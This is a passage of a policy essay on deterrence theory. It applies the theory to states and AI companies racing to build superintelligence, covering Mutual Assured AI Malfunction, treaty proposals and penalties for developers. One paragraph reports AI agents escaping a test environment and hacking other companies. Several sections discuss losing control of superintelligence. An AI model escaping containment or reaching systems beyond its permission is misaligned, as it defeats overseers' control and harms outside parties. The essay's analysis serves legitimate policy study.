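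| Share of adversaries that are undeterrable | Chance that a verdict of "undeterrable" is right |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent |

A base rate of 5 per cent may be too low. Governments spend most of their effort assessing hostile states with dangerous weapons or a history of aggression, and a larger share of these may be undeterrable. The share also depends on the act, and is probably much higher for building nuclear weapons than for using them. An assessor has to choose a base rate for the particular act and threat, but the historical record contains too few cases to supply one.

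A second opinion can help a great deal if it is independent. In the example with a base rate of 5 per cent, if two assessors make their mistakes independently and both say "undeterrable", they would be right about 46 per cent of the time. But analysts often share sources and assumptions, as most American agencies did over Iraq's weapons in 2002. If the second assessor repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance that they are right stays at 17 per cent.

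### When to act on a doubtful verdict

Preventive action can make sense even when a government thinks an adversary can probably be deterred. Let u be the probability that the adversary is undeterrable and will do the act. Let L be the loss that preventive action would avert, and K the loss it would cause. Suppose, for simplicity, that a deterrable adversary does no harm if left alone.

As with the earlier condition for attacking a suspected nuclear programme, the government does better to act when u × L is greater than K, which means when

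u > K / L.

If u is 17 per cent and the loss is 100, the government should wait if prevention costs 30 but act if it costs 10, even though the verdict is probably wrong.

So an error rate alone cannot show that a preventive policy was foolish. Someone who defends the invasion of Iraq can accept that the alarm was probably false and still argue that the possible loss was large enough to justify it. That argument depends on K and L, which officials can misjudge as badly as they misjudge the adversary. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration underestimated K. Friedman notes that they made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards. An official can also justify almost any attack by imagining a large enough L, so the estimate of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the judgement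 about the adversary.

An attack may also provoke the harm it was meant to prevent. Let t be the probability that this happens. Acting then costs K + t × L, and the government should act only when

u > K / L + t.

If K is 10, L is 100 and t is 20 per cent, u must be above 30 per cent, so a verdict that is right 17 per cent of the time no longer justifies an attack. When t is as high as u, no attack is worthwhile, however small K is. The CIA's letter of October 2002 warned that invading Iraq carried this danger.

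Precautions that do not threaten the adversary have a much lower K and a t close to zero. Extra troops on a border might cost 1, compared with losses of 100 from a surprise attack, so they would be worthwhile if they had more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing it. In the example with a base rate of 5 per cent, assessors judge 770 of the 1,000 adversaries deterrable and are wrong about ten of them, or 1.3 per cent. That is above the 1 per cent threshold, so a government should pay for the troops even when it judges the adversary deterrable.

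## Whether governments can be deterred from building superintelligence

Governments that fear a rival's AI projects have no past cases to help them judge whether the rival can be deterred. Nobody has built superintelligence, and no state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI projects to prevent it.

### What MAIM threatens

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence before it could succeed. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They reasoned that a state with sole control could develop weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even make their nuclear forces useless, while a state that lost control of the system would put everyone in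 danger.

The threatened sabotage ranges from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. A state would start with the milder measures, which would show its rival how serious it was and give the rival time to back down. The threat is mainly one of denial. Unlike nuclear retaliation, it can work even if the victim does not know who was responsible, because a project that keeps failing is a bad investment either way.

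In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers, would clearly justify sabotage. They think this is the most likely way for a country to leap ahead of its rivals and a plausible way to lose control of AI.

Proponents of deterrence expect governments to back down because advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could protect its projects better, but only by diverting time and effort it needs for the race to build superintelligence.

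### Why a state might race anyway

David Abecassis disputed this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt work on superintelligence. He listed seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on work by RAND's Michael Mazarr, and found problems with MAIM under each.

| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
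| A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Progress is gradual, so a state can creep forward without an obvious violation |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do |
| Rivals can communicate it clearly | The original proposal does not define it precisely |
| The state believes its rivals can carry out the threat | Sabotage may only delay a project |
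| The state believes they are willing to | Open attacks could lead to a wider war |
| The threat outweighs the gain | The gain may be lasting world dominance |
| The state responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may push its leaders into a gamble |

The last two conditions concern the state's own decision. If its leaders expect superintelligence to bring world dominance, a delay matters little compared with a chance at it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop anyone, though he admits the sample is small. Threatening punishment as well would give the state more to lose by continuing, but would also bring the two sides closer to war.

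Abecassis is less certain about how leaders would respond to the possible gains and losses. Governments are often cautious, and a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the gamble looked good on average. But leaders who thought a rival was about to win might take risks they would normally refuse.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or its rivals sabotage it. Obeying therefore has "essentially the same costs" as suffering the attack, so the state may as well continue and risk being attacked. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

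### What the state expects if it stops

The condition for restraint shows when the RAND objection holds. Trying to build superintelligence costs a great deal even if the attempt fails, so let k be what the state spends on it and cannot recover. If p is the chance that sabotage works, racing is worth G − p × (G + C) − k on average. The state holds back when

p > (G − R − k) / (G + C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and trying costs 5. Suppose also that, apart from that 5, a state whose project fails is no worse off than it is today, so C is zero.

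| What the state expects if it holds back | R | C | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay where it is today | 0 | 0 | 95 per cent |
| Its rival verifiably stops too | 40 | 0 | 55 per cent |
| Its rival wins | −50 | 0 | Impossible (145 per cent) |
| Its rival wins, but racing also brings punishment | −50 | 200 | 48 per cent |

The top row matches the RAND objection. A state that tries and fails ends up just 5 worse off than one that holds back, so sabotage deters it only if it is almost certain to work. A verified promise that the rival will stop too lowers the required chance that sabotage works by 40 points. If the state expects its rival to win, even certain sabotage gives it no reason to stop. Punishment can restore deterrence, but only if the threatened harm is twice the gains from superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine what could do that much harm short of a major war.

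The impossible row assumes that both sides' projects fail if the state races. If its own project fails and the rival wins anyway, the state also loses 50, and the threshold is 97 per cent, so it would hold back only if sabotage was almost certain.

Losing the race might not be so terrible. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could probably steal an American superintelligence, and that a country behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Leaders who believed this would put R closer to zero and have less reason to race. So whether a government can be deterred from building superintelligence depends heavily on what it expects its rivals to do if it stops, and how much it fears the result.

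### A rival that races "at all costs"

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. The rival would learn from mild sabotage how alarmed others were. It would have to divert resources from research to protecting its projects. If it ignored every warning and demand for inspections, other governments would know its intentions and could consider stronger action.

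This reply is partly about slowing a rival and learning what it wants, which may be valuable but are not deterrence. A rival that would accept any cost cannot, by definition, be deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would behave this way if it expected the response they describe. That prediction may be right, but it is so far untested.

Their better argument is that states should threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion. A rival that would never give up AI might still give up one of these methods, because it could then keep the rest of its AI programme. The RAND objection does not account for this. Suppose that continuing ordinary AI work is worth 20, and that sabotage would ruin this work and leave the state 20 worse off than today. The threshold then falls from 95 per cent to about 63.

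Abecassis doubts that states could separate permitted work from a recursion. A model that is good at programming is also likely to be good at AI research, so a state could move from permitted work to a recursion very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. Abecassis would prefer an earlier red line, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could monitor compliance with these limits more easily, which raises p, but the state would also have to give up more useful AI, which lowers R.

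The two sides also disagree about how clear a red line has to be. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. The *Joint Operating Concept* recommended this kind of ambiguity only against cautious adversaries, and leaders willing to gamble on superintelligence may not be cautious.

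### Fear of losing control

The prize of 100 depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that doubts about control could put a moratorium in a state's own interest. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

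If a safe win is worth 100 and losing control would do D of harm, then

G = 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × D.

If D is 300, G falls to 40. When D is about 567, G is zero and there is nothing to race for.

The effect of a smaller prize depends on what the rival does. If G is 40 and the rival verifiably stops, so that R is also 40, the state holds back without any threat. If R is zero, deterrence still requires an 88 per cent chance of sabotage, because even a modest prize is worth trying for when failure does the state little harm. If the rival will race regardless, fear of losing control makes restraint less attractive, because the rival might lose control too. With the same 15 per cent risk, R falls from −50 to about −88. A government that fears losing control may therefore strongly want both countries to stop but refuse to stop alone.

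Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its win may end in catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally matched, the race is winner-takes-all, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas then imply that if one state pauses, the other should pause too when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If one races, the other should pause only when losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures, each state should pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it does not.

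Doubt about who would win makes pausing easier. Doubling the technological uncertainty in the model lowers the two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2. In another, more worrying case in the model, the leader pauses and a state that is behind races to overtake it.

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and the harm from losing control as known. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders act on what they believe about this harm. They argue that concern is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and some later evidence suggests otherwise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

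### One estimate of whether MAIM would work

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability that each is true if the earlier ones are. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China must decide whether to sabotage the American effort.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
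|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70 per cent | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60 per cent | It could not trust American promises once the United States was dominant | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
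| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 per cent | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The result would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

In most of the other 75 per cent, China never carries out serious sabotage. Delaney puts the chance that China does not see the danger at 30 per cent, and the chance that it sees the danger but does too little about it at 28 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent, in which China does carry out serious sabotage, divides into 25 per cent in which the United States gives way and 17 per cent in which it carries on. So Delaney thinks MAIM will probably fail, but mainly because China may never carry out the threat,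 not because the United States cannot be deterred.

Delaney's second claim also leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence. If the United States expected sabotage and decided not to race, China would have no reason to attack, and the claim would count as false. Miller found a similar problem in counts of nuclear sanctions. Delaney recognises that the United States might hold back in advance but does not estimate how likely this is.

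### What rivals can see

Sabotage can stop a project only if rivals notice the project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Agencies also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than they can report it. The spying needed to monitor a project may also look like an attempt to steal it.

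Arnold describes two ways American officials could misjudge China's AI program. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and order an attack. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design until China had already won the race.

Both errors weaken deterrence. In the example above, a state whose rival verifiably stopped would hold back only if sabotage was at least 55 per cent likely to succeed. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing a secret project in time and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it, p is only 49 per cent, so the state cheats. If there is also a one-in-four chance that rivals will wrongly accuse a compliant state and wipe out what it gained from the agreement, R falls from 40 to 30 and the threshold rises to 65 per cent.

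Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis had already called this reasoning circular, because a state needs to see whether its rival has crossed the line before it can credibly threaten to respond. Spying could supply some of that information, but perhaps not enough to justify risking a war.

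### Whether Beijing is racing

The public evidence so far does not support the assumption, common in the American debate, that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, examines China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. He thinks it might never be.

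Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the most capable model. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

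The main evidence on the other side comes from companies. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, along with more than $53 billion of investment in AI over three years. But Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. He attributes the limits on Chinese laboratories to American export controls and a shortage of capital, so their modest spending does not show what they would do with more chips.

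Beijing's public statements don't settle whether it is racing to build superintelligence, because a government racing in secret would have good reason to sound relaxed. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its programme. Still, Washington should be careful about reading its own ambitions into China's behaviour. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American officials came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. An analyst who holds these beliefs may fall into mirror imaging by assuming that any sensible Chinese leader holds them too.

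If China is not racing to build superintelligence, nobody has yet tested whether threats could stop it. Threats could also prompt it to start racing. Mao's confrontations with the United States in the 1950s strengthened his resolve to build a nuclear bomb, and preparations to attack Chinese data centres might have a similar effect. Talks are a less threatening way to find out what China wants. In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

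### The cost of a wrong verdict

A government that decides its rival cannot be deterred may consider a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the other was clearly about to gain a decisive advantage.

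In the earlier rule, u > K / L + t, u is the chance that the rival is undeterrable, K / L is the harm from attacking as a share of the loss averted, and t is the chance that attacking provokes that loss. If the loss is human extinction, K / L is small even for a terrible war, so the decision depends almost entirely on u and t. Officials would have very little evidence for estimating either. An attack might also drive the surviving projects into secrecy, where their developers could take more risks, which would raise t.

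Some MIRI researchers want a treaty that would make attacks less necessary but still allow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the coalition's council. These measures would raise R by showing each state that the others had stopped, and raise p by making cheating easier to detect.

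The draft also authorises "protective actions" against any state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, whether or not it has joined the agreement. These actions include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations. The attacking state must explain its purpose publicly and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government.

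These limits address one problem from earlier cases. Saddam had little reason to believe that disarming would save him, whereas a state facing protective actions would know how to end them. But any member can attack if it has "credible evidence", and the draft does not specify how strong that evidence must be. The coalition's council reviews each action, but the attack may be over by then, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Members promise not to retaliate against measured attacks, but states outside the agreement have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though those strikes left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium.

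Stokes also wants the United States to prepare for the possible use of force. One of his report's nine recommendations is an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Press coverage emphasised possible military strikes on Chinese data centres, but the report also recommends talks with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

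Such an exercise could make an attack look less attractive, as Robert Johnson's studies of a nuclear China did in 1963 and 1964, partly by showing how little it would achieve. Working out in advance what evidence would justify an attack could also stop officials from lowering the standard in a crisis. But Chinese officials can read the same press coverage. If they conclude that Washington has already decided to attack, they will expect to gain less from restraint.

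Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and spread out and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr's plan relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side can dominate the other. If it arrives suddenly, the promise will be hardest to keep when it matters most. Protecting data centres could also alarm the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, would treat a rival that did so while refusing inspections as preparing a bid for dominance.

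## Whether AI companies can be deterred from building superintelligence

An AI company's government can fine it, cut off its electricity and jail its managers, which is more power than any state has over a rival state. This makes it harder to argue that a company cannot be deterred than that a government cannot. The people who come closest to making that argument about companies are usually making a different point.

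### What critics of the companies say

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that executives at top AI companies don't seem "rule-abiding or honest" enough for governments to make deals with them. They want governments to impose a halt instead, which assumes that the companies would obey or that the authorities could make them.

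In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that Elon Musk would not have ended up in charge of an AI company if arguments could cure his "groundless optimism", and he says the same of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. But people who cannot be persuaded may still obey a law they think foolish. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that AI chief executives "don't care what the public wants", but says a sane society would shut their companies down and put them on trial.

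In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained why the government did not want to stop the companies: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He did not say that the government would fail if it tried to stop them.

### Four reasons to press on

A developer might continue despite a threat for any of four reasons. Each affects a different part of the condition for restraint, p > (G − R) / (G + C).

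| Reason | Effect on the condition | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| It expects a rival to build superintelligence first | R is low | A rule that also stops the rival |
| It thinks the benefits outweigh the danger | G is high | Evidence of danger, or a more certain penalty |
| It welcomes AI replacing humans | G stays high even if humans lose control | Blocking the project, or threatening something else it values |
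| It expects its government to shield it | p is low | A government or court willing to enforce the law |

### Fear that a rival will build it first

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to help create the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

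Suppose, with invented numbers, that success would leave a company 100 better off than today and punishment would leave it 100 worse off. If it stops while its rivals carry on, it ends up 50 worse off, so it will stop only if it puts the chance of punishment above 75 per cent. If the same law also stops its rivals, so that stopping leaves it 20 better off, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. To lower the threshold to 40 per cent without restraining the rivals, the government would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 275.

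In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The company in this example is in one because it would still rather have 100 than 20 after its rivals stop, so it would take a threat to make it stop. A company that seriously feared losing control might value success at less than 20, and would then need only a reliable promise that its rivals would stop too.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this fear of losing to rivals by stopping alone. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and in June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A company that wanted to keep going while sounding responsible would also have done both.

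Public statements are weak evidence of whether AI companies can be deterred, because executives risk little by asking for a law that nobody expects Congress to pass. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* notes that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time. The essay calls their insistence that coordination is impossible "awfully convenient". Musk, for example, said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, but did not endorse a proposed American moratorium on new data centres that quoted him, according to WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*. He could reply that the moratorium would not have stopped China.

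A company may also benefit from seeming impossible to stop, because lawmakers may then not try to stop it. Some leaders have similarly hoped to benefit from seeming mad.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bores is not neutral, since a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president has campaigned against him. But audits would make a slowdown easier to enforce, so a company that wanted one would have reason to support them.

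David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the chief executives of AI companies were scared of what they were building and wanted something to "defuse the race", but generally did not believe that was possible, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. If he is right, a believable plan to stop everyone would change their behaviour more than a harsher threat against each of them.

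OpenAI's response to a security breach is better evidence than a petition, because the company lost development time. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. It paused some of its model development. By September it had released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI can evidently pause for a while when it sees a danger to itself, but this is weak evidence of whether it would give up superintelligence.

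### Belief that the benefits outweigh the danger

Some leaders talk mostly about the benefits. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Others accept that the danger is large. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and described the remaining probability as the chance that "everything goes fine".

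If a safe success is worth 100 and a catastrophe would do 300 of harm, G falls from 60 at a 10 per cent risk to zero at 25 per cent, the two ends of Amodei's range. Evidence that moved his estimate from the bottom of the range to the top could therefore remove his incentive to build superintelligence, unless he also thought that a rival would build it anyway. He seems to worry about that. In 2025 he said that building too fast risked losing control, but that building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win.

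Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that more warnings would help. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from their supplement, they note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They suspect that AI leaders, by contrast, have grown used to enormous risks, or repeat arguments about extinction without really feeling that it could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed opponents of the companies and are guessing at what these leaders think, though they have talked to many of them.

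Musk gave a different reason in June 2025, saying that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Someone who thinks extinction is equally likely whether or not he takes part can leave it out of his decision. That leaves only the money, influence and excitement of the work, and a court can threaten all three. An engineer who reasons this way may therefore be easier to deter with an ordinary prison sentence than one who believes his work will save the world.

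### Welcoming AI as a successor

A few people in the field have suggested that human extinction might be acceptable. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher and pioneer of reinforcement learning, imagined AIs killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Sutton has no large laboratory of his own, and Page no longer runs Google, though he and Sergey Brin still control most of the votes in its parent company.

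The Truthdig article attributes similar wishes to Amodei and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because they have talked about uploading minds or merging with machines. The article treats uploading and merging as forms of extinction. But these remarks do not show that either man would welcome being replaced, since someone who hopes to live on in a machine has good reason to fear an AI that would kill him.

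Fear of losing control does not restrain someone who would be happy with AI successors. In the earlier example about governments, that fear cut the value of success from 100 to 40, but for him it is still 100. If restraint is worth 20 and punishment is worth minus 100, he is deterred only when he thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for someone who has the fear. He is harder to deter, but he still wants a particular successor to exist, which his project will not produce if inspectors shut it down, and he probably wants to stay out of prison.

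### Expecting protection from the government

Bessent's remark gave companies some reason to expect protection, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The government also has an economic reason to be lenient. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on what investors believe about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in the same shares. Closing a leading laboratory might cost millions of voters part of their savings. Like Ellsberg's blackmailer, the government would hurt itself by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat less believable.

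In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, and the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for the AI industry. Earlier that year the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and it sued when the government moved to cut it off from defence work. So a company may resist even a costly threat over something it cares about, and this administration is willing to punish a company that defies it. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI, so the dispute does not show that the government would punish a company for building superintelligence.

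Foreign governments might also threaten a company that its own government protects, as in the MAIM proposal. But a change in its own government's policy would probably matter more, because that government can act without starting a war.

### What a company can lose

Regulators already have some power over AI companies. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of its business, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has predicted that the law will be the biggest "rate limiter" on powerful AI, because problems will reach the courts before the systems can cause the most serious harm.

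Chips are an even more direct means of control, since only a few companies can design and make the most advanced ones. Yudkowsky wants governments to gather them into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He points out that ruining a single AI company would achieve little, because others would buy its chips. Chip makers also test the limits of the rules. After the United States restricted exports to China in 2022, Nvidia complied by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits. This undermined the purpose of the restrictions, and Washington tightened them a year later.

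Large data centres also need permits and a lot of electricity, and a company cannot easily hide one or move it abroad. Its staff can leave, which gives them some influence. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. If enough researchers refused to work on an illegal project, the project would fail without a police raid, though other people might take their jobs.

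Threatening a founder may not be enough to deter his company. Yudkowsky thinks that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would dismiss and replace him. But directors and investors who faced ruin under a new law might also replace a founder who wanted to defy it. They would have trouble doing this at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

### Certain penalties and severe ones

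In the condition for restraint, raising the probability of punishment deters an actor more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. Enforcement both stops the project, so the actor loses its gain G, and imposes a penalty C. If the probability of punishment is p, the actor's expected loss is p × (G + C). When p is 0.3 and G and C are both 100, the expected loss is 60. Doubling the penalty raises it to 90, while doubling the probability raises it to 120.

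The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The evidence on companies is thinner. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied 410 Australian nursing homes in 1991 and found only limited evidence that certainty made the homes more likely to obey quality rules, and none that severity did. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random and inspected, compared with similar workplaces it had not picked.

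In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey and her colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found that a mixture of measures, including inspections and cooperation with companies, worked better than punishment alone. This is encouraging for proposals to license and inspect AI laboratories. But the studies mostly concern routine offences, where breaking the rules saves a company some money. Nobody has measured how companies respond when they think they could gain control of the most powerful technology ever made.

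*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the same supplement, argues that even large penalties may leave a company strong. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in an aircraft whose crashes killed 346 people. Both paid large settlements and remain among the largest companies in their industries. Two famous cases cannot show how companies usually behave, but Volkswagen's also illustrates why the likelihood of being caught matters. Its software cleaned up the exhaust only when it recognised an official test, so for years inspections had little chance of detecting the cheating.

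The authorities would also have to punish a company before it succeeded in building superintelligence. Afterward, the company might be too powerful for any court to punish if it could control the superintelligence, and courts might no longer exist if nobody could. So p has to be the chance that the authorities find and stop the project before it succeeds.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

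Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban building or deploying AI that outperforms humans in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

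*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill, proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forced closure and legal dissolution. By comparison, a Senate bill from 2025, described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for breaking its rules on testing advanced AI. A company fined the minimum every day for a year would owe $365 million, about 0.2 per cent of the average amount that the four biggest American spenders on AI each planned to invest in 2026.

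A company can treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business, but it would not survive dissolution. Prison also punishes managers who might otherwise let one company fail and start another. The department's charters and monitoring may matter more than either penalty, because they would make violations more likely to be discovered.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill is too broad. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said that today's models can automate research. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

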